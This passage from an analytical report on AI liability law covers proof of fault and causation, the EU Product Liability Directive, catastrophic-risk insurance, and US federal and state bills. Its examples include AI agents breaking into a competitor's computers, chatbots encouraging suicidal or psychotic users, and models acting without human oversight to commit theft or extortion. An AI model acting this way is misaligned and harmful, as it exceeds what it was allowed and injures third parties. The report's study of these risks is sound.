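The two proposals would treat the monitored agent in the earlier example differently. A developer that had installed the $50,000 monitor could argue under the Hawley–Murphy bill that it had set reasonable limits, so the victims of the remaining four break-ins would probably recover nothing. Under Trahan's draft, the developer would owe them the $80,000, which would give it a reason to keep looking for better precautions. Victims also would not have to prove what a reasonable limit was.

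The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, also contains a liability clause, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The clause directly addresses the problem of intent, because it would impose liability for actions that no human planned. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other federal bills.

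The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a competitor's price list "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. The user will say that he never asked for a break-in, and the developer will say that he meant to include one. If the developer is right, the clause might not apply, and the competitor would be left to sue a user who may have no money. Congress could avoid much of this by making the developer pay first and then letting it recover the money from a user who had asked for the crime, as British insurers will be able to recover from car manufacturers.

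Strict liability for developers also has a drawback when somebody else could prevent the harm more cheaply. The clinic that gave its agent an administrator's password would have little reason to be more careful if the developer always paid. Developers could respond by charging careless customers more, refusing to let agents use such passwords, or writing contracts that make deployers share the cost. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would forbid some of these contracts, which would protect small businesses from unfair terms but might also remove a way to reward careful ones.

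Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks that liability could restrain agents if legislators changed the rules. This seems right for agents that cause expensive damage but is less convincing for the Medicare breach, because a developer strictly liable for minor effects still pays only minor damages. A break-in can reveal a serious weakness without costing anyone much, and a victim who doesn't know about it can't sue.

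Reporting rules fit such cases better. The 1842 Act required British railway companies to report a serious accident within forty-eight hours, whether or not anyone sued. The Australian government, by contrast, waited about three months to learn of the incident involving its own portal. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the SAFE AI Act's main requirements.

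## Systems nobody can fully explain: proving fault and cause, 2022–2026

In most lawsuits, even a victim who hears about an AI incident promptly must prove what the developer did wrong and that this caused the harm. Lawyers often complain that this is impossible because AI is a "black box". The phrase covers three separate difficulties, and a legal rule that solves one may not help with the others.

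### Missing records, unexplained outputs and rival causes

The plaintiff may lack the developer's records. A family suing over a chatbot does not know which safety tests the company ran, what the results were or who decided to release the model. Patients injured by the Therac-25 likewise could not inspect its software, and Justice Traynor described the same problem with bottling plants in 1944.

Even the developer may be unable to explain a model's output. A foundation model is a mathematical function whose numbers come from training rather than from a programmer, so there is usually no faulty line of code to find. Boilers were also poorly understood in the 1820s, when engineers were still arguing about whether exploding hydrogen was to blame for accidents. But the Franklin Institute's experiments helped explain boiler explosions in general, and Fritz Hager could trigger the Therac-25's error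 himself once he could type fast enough. A chatbot's error can be harder to reproduce because the chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may replace the model before anyone understands it.

The harm may also have several possible causes. This was rarely a problem in locomotive accidents, where it was clear what had crushed a brakeman, but it was a serious problem in asbestos cases, because a smoker who had worked with asbestos might have developed lung cancer anyway. The chatbot cases look more like the asbestos cases. In *Raine*, as Ramakrishnan notes, OpenAI has alleged that the user was already mentally ill.

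Deciding whether a developer was careless depends less on explaining the system's outputs than the attention they get might suggest. Ramakrishnan points out that courts do not need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was negligent, and they judge car manufacturers by their policies, release decisions and fatality rates. They can judge AI developers the same way. Abraham and Rabin, who proposed the compensation fund for automated vehicles, instead expect expensive disputes over obscure engineering failures.

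Those disputes seem more likely over causation, because the plaintiff has to show that the developer's carelessness made a difference. Suppose a company skipped a two-week safety test and its chatbot later gave somebody dangerous advice. The plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the company would then have fixed it or delayed the release. Weil thinks opacity will make this so hard to prove that developers should be strictly liable.

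American courts have often been generous to plaintiffs about such gaps in proof. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The sailor might well have been dead already, but the court awarded full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed her twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

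A company that skipped a test for dangerous medical advice could face the same inference if its chatbot gave such advice. But these precedents leave a lot to the judge's discretion, and they don't help when the statistics suggest that something else probably caused the injury.

### When one case in three is due to the machine

Suppose 100,000 people with depression use a chatbot for a year. Without it, 2 per cent of them would have needed hospital treatment, but with it 3 per cent do. There are 3,000 admissions instead of 2,000, so the chatbot accounts for 1,000 of them. If r₀ is the risk without the system and r₁ the risk with it, the share of cases due to the system is

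(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3.

Each of the 3,000 patients has only a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the chatbot, below the balance of probabilities (more than 50 per cent) that civil courts normally require. Without better evidence about individual patients, all of them lose, even if everyone agrees that the chatbot put 1,000 people in hospital. If each admission costs $30,000, the developer pays nothing for $30 million of harm.

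The rule instead makes the developer pay too much once a system more than doubles the risk. If the chatbot raised the risk from 2 to 5 per cent, it would have caused 3,000 of the 5,000 admissions, or 60 per cent. All 5,000 patients could then win, and the developer would pay $150 million for $90 million of harm.

Under proportional liability, each patient recovers a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. In the original example, each would get $10,000, and the 3,000 payments would total $30 million, exactly the amount of harm. This gives the developer the right incentive but compensates victims less well. Two thirds of the money goes to people who would have been in hospital anyway, and the real victims recover only a third of their losses. It also produces many small claims, some of them too small to justify a lawyer's time.

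Courts already do something similar in a few areas. If a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of a cure, many American states let the patient recover damages for that lost chance. In 2006 Britain's highest court ruled that employers who had exposed workers to asbestos were liable for the resulting cancer only in proportion to the risk each had created, but Parliament restored full liability for that cancer within months.

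The 2 and 3 per cent figures would also be hard to estimate. People who confide in chatbots may already be more depressed than other people, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the danger. The subtraction also measures only the net effect. If the chatbot kept 500 people out of hospital and put 1,500 others in, there would still be 3,000 admissions instead of 2,000, but the chatbot would have caused half of them, not a third.

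In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) proposed settling some claims outside court, through guarantee schemes at least partly funded by the AI industry. These would cover harm that nobody could foresee or that would cost too much to litigate. A fund could pay without deciding who was careless, but it would still have to decide which of the 3,000 patients to pay, and how much.

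### Inferring carelessness from the accident

*Res ipsa loquitur* could help a plaintiff who has no records, because it lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. One American version of the rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which is a poor test for a chatbot that responds to its user. Under a more flexible version, the court decides whether negligence ordinarily causes accidents of this type, which requires some idea of how often the same thing happens to careful developers.

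Suppose half of all chatbot conversations are with carefully developed models, which encourage a suicidal user once in a billion conversations. The other half are with carelessly developed models, which do so ten times in a billion. Ten out of every eleven incidents then involve carelessly developed models, so an incident is strong evidence of carelessness. If carefully developed models account for nine tenths of conversations instead, the careless share of incidents falls to about 53 per cent. Judges don't yet have the rough sense of such rates for chatbots that they had for falling crates.

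The malfunction doctrine serves the same purpose in products liability. It suited cases like Mrs Henningsen's, because the steering of a ten-day-old car should not fail. But it shares the limits of products liability. A court would first have to accept that an AI system is a product, and the doctrine would not cover an agent that a company used only internally.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes bringing the doctrine into negligence, which has no such limits. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could go to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. A malfunction could be behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as stealing money. It could also be behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation, such as agreeing with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting against him. In a stronger version, the developer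 would then have to prove it had been careful.

One practical advantage is that plaintiffs would depend less on expert witnesses. Many people who understand the most advanced models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in those companies. Outside evaluators need the developers' cooperation to test models, so they have reason not to testify against the developers.

If plaintiffs don't need evidence of carelessness, they may stop looking for it, and lawsuits would then reveal less about how companies make decisions. Ramakrishnan doubts that much would be lost, because evidence of bad conduct still increases damages. In *Raine*, for example, the parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

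The proposal works best for shocking behaviour. It is less useful when a model overlooks a clause in a contract, or when a user has spent hours tricking it into misbehaving, since models from careful developers also fail in these ways. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

### Records, repeat runs and reversed burdens

When a plaintiff lacks records that the defendant holds, the most direct remedy is a court order to disclose them. American courts already give plaintiffs broad access to a defendant's documents, but many European courts do not. A disclosure order helps only if the records exist. For an AI system, the most useful records are the full conversation or log of actions, the developer's test results, and a copy of the model as it was at the time of the accident, since the developer may have changed it several times afterward.

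With the original model and a record of the conversation, experts could sometimes prove causation without explaining how the model works. Suppose a developer left out a standard safety step. Experts could give the model the same conversation 1,000 times and count 40 dangerous replies, then repeat the test on a version that includes the step and count 4. By the earlier formula, (40 − 4) / 40, there is a 90 per cent chance that the omission caused the dangerous reply. Such a test was impossible with a boiler that had already exploded. It would be harder for an agent that had acted on live websites, because the websites will have changed. It would also not show whether the chatbot's reply caused what the user did next.

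A legislature or court can also reverse the burden of proof, as Congress did for steamboat explosions in 1838, so that the developer has to show that it was careful. This makes sense for carelessness, because the developer has the records, but it works less well for causation. In the hospital example, the developer could meet the burden by pointing out that two in three of the patients would have been admitted anyway.

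The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises another of its model bills, argues that "Victims can't prove what they can't see". Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence or a defect. This would help them when records are missing, but they would still have to show that a particular company's model caused the catastrophe.

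### Europe's withdrawn proposal

In September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the *AI Liability Directive* to ease the burden of proof in fault-based lawsuits over AI. The Commission argued in the explanatory memorandum that AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity could make it too expensive for victims to identify who was responsible and prove their case. It added that national judges might adapt existing rules to help victims, but businesses could not predict how and might face 27 different sets of rules.

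Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence, and could have presumed causation in some cases. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) explained that a victim would have to show that somebody had broken a relevant obligation and that this was reasonably likely to be linked to the AI's performance. The defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that something else had caused the damage. If a delivery company ignored its drone's instructions about high winds and the drone hit a cyclist, she would have to prove that the company ignored the instructions, but not exactly how this led the software to steer into her.

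The Commission chose a mild measure. Businesses had warned against completely reversing the burden of proof, and most of those it consulted thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review.

That made the proposal easier to defend but less useful. Article 1, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, limited the disclosure rules to "high-risk" AI systems, although the rules on the burden of proof covered AI in general. Someone hurt by a chatbot that wasn't high-risk might have been unable to get the records needed to prove that an obligation had been broken, and so unable to use the presumption.

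In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The incidents involving AI agents have since revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use a system.

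Other members disagree about whether to bring the rules back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The example is a poor one because EU law has covered defective chargers since the 1980s.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces those 1985 rules and extends coverage to software. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm that their defective products cause to individuals, even without proof that they were careless. The preamble, printed in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), says that software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an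 AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially.

According to the preamble, however, information is not a product, which may make chatbot cases harder for claimants. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a bad skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong.

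The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. Some chatbot users who suffered breakdowns might therefore have a better claim in Europe than under American negligence law. But companies can't claim, nor can people whose only harm is financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses their money.

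A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can make the company present its evidence in a form people can understand. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The preamble's example of a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

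A further presumption applies when proof would be excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity. The victim then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link with the damage, is likely. According to the preamble, victims do not have to explain how an AI system works, or even why its workings make proof difficult.

The directive does not define "likely". A one-in-three chance may not be enough, and even if it were, the developer could try to rebut the presumption with the same statistics. The new rules should therefore help most when records are missing and least when the harm has other possible causes.

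Manufacturers have several defences, including proof that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from software they still control, such as a faulty update, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. These exceptions suit AI well because developers keep changing their models.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. This is called the development-risk defence, and member states can restrict it. Its effect on AI will depend on how specifically courts describe a defect. A developer could argue that nobody could have discovered that its model would encourage one particular delusion, and the victim could answer that everybody knew it might encourage delusions. The preamble states that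 a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, which supports the victim. But that passage concerns what counts as defective, not the defence, and courts will have to reconcile the two.

Another defence is that the manufacturer never put the product on the market or into service. If an unreleased American model wrecked a European's files during a test, that person might have no claim under the directive.

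The new rules cover products released after 8 December 2026. A chatbot launched in 2025 normally stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification makes it count as a new product, even if the modification comes from an update or the chatbot's own continuous learning.

A directive normally takes effect through national laws, and not all of these are ready. Germany's new law covers apps, other software and AI from 9 December and lets consumers claim for lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's draft was open for comment until 12 November, and Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A directive binds governments but generally not private companies, so until Austria passes its law, an Austrian hurt by a new app may have to rely on the old law, which judges can interpret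 broadly only within limits.

### When it pays not to know

Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from studying their own models, as Ramakrishnan warns. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a flaw that would do $50 million of harm. A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million, and a fix costs $15 million. Testing the model, and fixing the flaw if there is one, has an expected cost of $2.5 million ($1 million plus 10 per cent of $15 million) and averts $5 million of expected harm.

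The company should run the test. But without test results, victims would have little evidence and might win only one time in five. The company's expected liability would then be 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $1 million, so it saves money by not testing.

Strict liability would not solve this. Victims would still need evidence that the model caused the harm, and proof that the company knew of the danger could still bring punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability might encourage riskier releases. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but if it publishes the model for download, victims of a cyberattack will find it much harder to show which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury could at least decide that publishing the model was careless.

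To discourage developers from avoiding knowledge of harms, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for those that injure somebody and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or did not employ independent investigators. In the example, victims would win so rarely that the extra damages would have to exceed $75 million, on top of the original $50 million, before testing became the cheaper choice. He doubts that such penalties could fully offset the incentive not to investigate.

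A presumption against developers that did not test could work better. If the presumption raised the victims' chance of winning to four in five, the company's expected liability would be $4 million, and it would run the test even without the threat of extra damages. The EU directive similarly requires courts to presume a defect in a product that lacks logging, but only if another law requires that logging.

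Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, urged the US Senate to create duties of this kind, which would require developers to test for unexpected capabilities, monitor their models after release, report harm, and repair or withdraw models that remained dangerous. Arnold would require more work before release if the harm would be hard to contain or undo, and otherwise put more weight on detecting and fixing it quickly. A company that kept no records would then be breaking the law even if nobody sued, and an inspector could find out before an accident.

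These duties would also create documents that plaintiffs could use, so a developer might run the required test and avoid others that could reveal worse problems. Legislators could respond by keeping some safety reports out of court. Congress already bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although the parties can still use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI would have to let victims use the logs of their own accidents, or they would again have to sue without records.

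## Catastrophic losses, insurance and new statutes, 2025–2026

Even a victim with perfect evidence recovers little from a company that has run out of money. AI developers are far richer than the steamboat owners who could not pay their victims, but their models could also do far more damage, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid.

### Harm bigger than the company

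Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But company law normally protects the shareholders' other property, so the company can lose only the $10 billion it has. Its expected liability is 1 per cent of that, or $100 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion would leave society $9 billion better off but the company $900 million worse off, so the company would not buy it if it considered only its own finances.

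The safeguard would pay for itself only if at least $100 billion were at stake, because 1 per cent of $100 billion is $1 billion. Any remedy that works by making somebody pay afterwards has to put about that much at risk.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because, although investors then valued them at about $300 billion and $60 billion, much of that value lay in software and in staff, who can leave. These valuations are already out of date, but a company's value can still collapse just when it needs to raise money to compensate its victims.

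A $1 trillion loss would use up nearly all the spare capital of US property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion in total.

The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company more reckless, as Ramakrishnan points out. For example, a developer worth $10 billion that expects to lose a $12 billion lawsuit could release a risky model that is equally likely to earn $5 billion or to do another $5 billion of harm. Without the gamble, the shareholders would get nothing, so they lose nothing more if it fails and keep $3 billion if it succeeds.

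### Strict liability and punitive damages

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make a developer strictly liable if its models killed at least 100 people within a year, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could collect from any frontier developer that helped build the model. But the bill does not require insurance, so the company in the example would still have only $10 billion to lose.

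Strict liability could even discourage cheaper safeguards. Suppose an $80 million safeguard would halve the risk. Under strict liability, buying it would cut the company's expected liability from $100 million to $50 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if a jury would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would save the company the full $100 million. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for catastrophes partly for this reason. But the advantage disappears if jurors would also demand the $1 billion safeguard, because the company would do better to buy neither and risk bankruptcy.

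Ramakrishnan also answers Weil's argument that negligence is useless when nobody knows of a precaution that would have prevented the harm. He replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court took this view of drugs in 2014, holding that a company is negligent if it sells one it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. This answer works well for a model with little value, but a jury might find it hard to condemn the release of one that millions of people use safely.

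Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, proposes combining strict liability with larger punitive damages. When a developer causes an accident it can afford to pay for, the court would also charge it for the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose the flaw that creates the 1 per cent risk of disaster also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident. If a court would add $6 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the company's expected liability rises by $1.2 billion, which makes the $1 billion safeguard worthwhile.

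This is the most promising way to make liability work against a company that could not pay for a catastrophe, but it depends on smaller accidents being frequent enough to occur before a catastrophe. If the smaller accident had only a 2 per cent chance of happening, taking all of the company's $10 billion would add just $200 million to its expected liability. Weil accepts this limit and says his scheme can deter only large disasters that are linked to likelier small ones. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, so Weil would tie the size of the award to how closely the two risks are connected.

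American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the example they would be 120 times the compensation. Courts can consider harm that nearly happened, but a judge would have to accept an estimate of a disaster that has never happened.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses requiring insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. Compulsory insurance paid many victims of car accidents, but an AI insurer, like a boiler insurer, would have no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit. If the example company bought $20 billion of cover, $30 billion would be at stake, including its own assets. The expected loss would be $300 million, still too little to justify the safeguard.

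Trout supports a mandate for different reasons. He thinks the founders of young AI companies tend to be overconfident and that companies neglect safety research because their rivals would share the benefit. An insurer that covered several developers would have a reason to fund that research and could refuse to cover careless ones. He would limit the mandate to catastrophes and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they don't transfer the risk to an outsider who might object to it.

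Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. Nuclear power supports some of his argument, since insurers there have long varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' findings. But insurance does not automatically reward care. Flat car premiums in Massachusetts, for example, did little to reward careful drivers.

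### The nuclear model

When American companies began building nuclear plants in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. So in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to about $60 million of private insurance and capped liability at the total. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) reports that this $560 million limit applied from 1959 to 1982. Prices more than tripled over that period, so the cap lost over two thirds of its real value.

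Congress later made the industry provide most of the money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers. Private insurance pays the first $500 million or so. The operators of all the country's reactors then jointly pay up to about $13 billion, whichever reactor had the accident. The government is the third layer, but the Act only commits Congress to consider further compensation and does not fix an amount.

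The scheme has never faced a large accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The pool would be much too small for a disaster like Fukushima. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that Fukushima would cost about $190 billion, including the clean-up. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for the risk above it.

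A similar pool for AI could change the company's decision if it were big enough. Suppose the company pledges $10 billion and four larger rivals pledge $35 billion each, for a total of $150 billion. The 1 per cent risk would then cost the members $1.5 billion on average, of which the rivals would bear $1.4 billion. The rivals would gain by making the company install the $1 billion safeguard, even if they paid for it themselves. Five members could also watch each other more easily than the firms in Germany's large industrial insurance groups could. But the pool would be about eleven times as big as the nuclear one, and the larger companies have little reason to join voluntarily.

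It would also be harder to decide when the AI pool should pay. A reactor accident happens at a known site with a licensed operator, while an AI disaster might involve a stolen model, several developers or a criminal who used an AI system for only part of the work. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Congress relied on federal licensing and inspections, rather than Price-Anderson, to keep reactors safe.

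### What insurers are doing now

For years most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered many losses from it by default. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" a system that learns from data and can create content or responses.

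Several large insurers have filed exclusions of their own, and Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such forms. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warns brokers that the exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most of their clients have not checked.

Insurers worry most that one mistake can cause many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that passes an entire run of defective goods, so that the factory faces thousands of identical claims instead of one. Three companies supply more than 80 per cent of the foundation models that businesses use, so a flaw in one model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers on the same day. Car insurers rarely have this problem because most crashes are independent of one another.

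Some insurers are selling new cover for AI. Trout and colleagues found specialist policies with limits of up to $50 million, though these are expensive and often narrow. In Britain, some insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main business policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. There is no common standard yet.

AI exclusions matter most for ordinary accidents, because standard policies already excluded many catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. If patients win $2 million from a clinic whose AI agent gave them the wrong doses, but the clinic has only $300,000 and its insurance excludes AI, they will be left $1.7 million short. The exclusions can therefore make small deployers judgment-proof even if the developers are rich.

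The wording will also cause disputes. If a café worker asks a chatbot for a recipe and forgets to warn a customer about the nuts in it, the insurer may say that the customer's allergic reaction arose out of AI, while the café will say it arose out of the worker's carelessness.

### Bills that would change liability

Members of Congress have proposed different liability rules, and none of the federal bills discussed here is law. The CLAIM and SAFE AI Acts focus on what AI agents do to third parties. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a broader products-liability bill sponsored by Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

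The AI LEAD Act would also let a victim recover from the deployer instead if the developer cannot pay or is beyond the court's reach. This would help a patient injured in a large hospital by a bankrupt start-up's software, but it would help much less after a catastrophe that bankrupted a major developer, whose customers might be small firms.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft covers more kinds of harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers could be liable for financial losses, damaged reputations and psychological anguish, which negligence law often leaves uncompensated. They would also have to submit advanced systems for federal evaluation or pay at least $1 million a day. A hundred days of the minimum fine would equal the example company's entire expected liability for a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat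 of a lawsuit is weak by comparison.

The RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would instead reduce liability. A developer would be immune when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional used its AI for a client and the AI made an error. The developer would have to publish technical documents about the system and explain its known weaknesses. It would have to update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new problem. Developers could still be sued for recklessness or fraud.

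This goes further than the learned intermediary rule for medical devices, which covers only warnings. Under the RISE Act, a patient harmed by carelessly designed software could often sue only the doctor, who might have had good reason to trust it. Patients injured by approved medical devices can face a similar gap, but the FDA has at least reviewed those devices.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making developers do more to earn protection. Private bodies that the government licenses and supervises would certify developers that met a high standard of care. Certification would protect them from tort claims when customers misused their models, the kind of offer Haykel calls a "carrot".

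Immunity is worth only as much as the liability it removes. For the company in the example, immunity from the whole disaster would be worth at most $100 million, so it would not buy a $1 billion safeguard to get certified. Offering immunity in exchange for safeguards could still work for more common misuse. If a developer expected to pay $300 million a year to victims of fraud by its users, it might spend $100 million on better monitoring to be protected from that liability.

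The Future of Life Institute's model state bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat a frontier developer as a manufacturer and require it to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, a court could assume that the missing records would have helped the victim. Compliance with regulations would not by itself be a defence, so developers would not get the kind of protection *Riegel* gives device makers.

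The proposals differ most in what happens to a victim when the developer does not pay:

| Proposal | Victim's claim against the developer | Who else might pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Federal products-liability claim | The deployer, if the developer is insolvent |
| Blackburn's draft | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | A deployer that contributed to the harm |
| RISE Act | Barred for most professional errors | The professional, if careless |
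| Ball's certification plan | Barred for customers' misuse, if certified | The person who misused the model |
| Model bill on catastrophes | Strict liability above a threshold | Other developers of the same model |
| Model bill on product liability | Products liability, helped by record-keeping duties | Distributors and deployers that contributed |

### Rules that apply before the harm

A few states now make large developers act before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. According to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

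These laws cover some conduct that tort law handles badly. Ramakrishnan notes that California's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, will carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. Developers must therefore plan for wrongs that no human intended.

The fines are too small to change the example company's decision, since a $1 million fine is a thousandth of the cost of the safeguard. The laws depend more on publicity, as Britain's early railway inspectors did, and a company that writes its own safety framework is free to promise very little.

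Independent audits should make the promises easier to check. Illinois passed the first state law requiring them for large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028.

The federal government is relying on voluntary promises for now. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

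### Why liability cannot replace them

The main advantage of ex ante regulation is that it does not depend on the company's wealth. A regulator could require the $1 billion safeguard as a condition of releasing the model, and the company would have to buy it whether its expected liability was $100 million or nothing. Ramakrishnan considers regulation essential for this reason and because fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models.

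He also considers ways to repair liability, such as making a company's directors personally liable if the company causes a catastrophe and had not hired independent investigators. This might make directors more careful, but they can go bankrupt too. His view has changed since 2024, when he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says such capabilities are emerging.

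Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly, by making developers pay for the risks they impose on others. He disagrees with those who treat it as a stopgap until regulation arrives. His argument is right for harms that developers can afford to compensate. For larger harms, his scheme depends on near misses, whereas a regulator can act before one occurs.

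Regulators have their own weaknesses, including capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the people who regulate it. An auditor that an AI developer chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the first steamboat inspectors, who depended on owners' fees. Legislators could pay AI inspectors from public funds, as Congress eventually did for steamboats, and let injured people sue even if a system had passed inspection. But some proposals to exchange certification for immunity would remove that right to sue.

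Rules can also be written too early. Many AI laws and bills apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and both Future of Life Institute bills suggest a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Ball points out that reasoning models fell below many earlier thresholds although they were among the most capable models, because they gain much of their ability from training done after the main training run. He would regulate companies rather than models, since the models change almost every week.

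However, uncertainty about good practice is not a reason to prefer lawsuits. A jury deciding what reasonable care required faces the same uncertainty as a regulator, and does so after the disaster. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, uses the lack of settled norms as an argument against relying on tort law.

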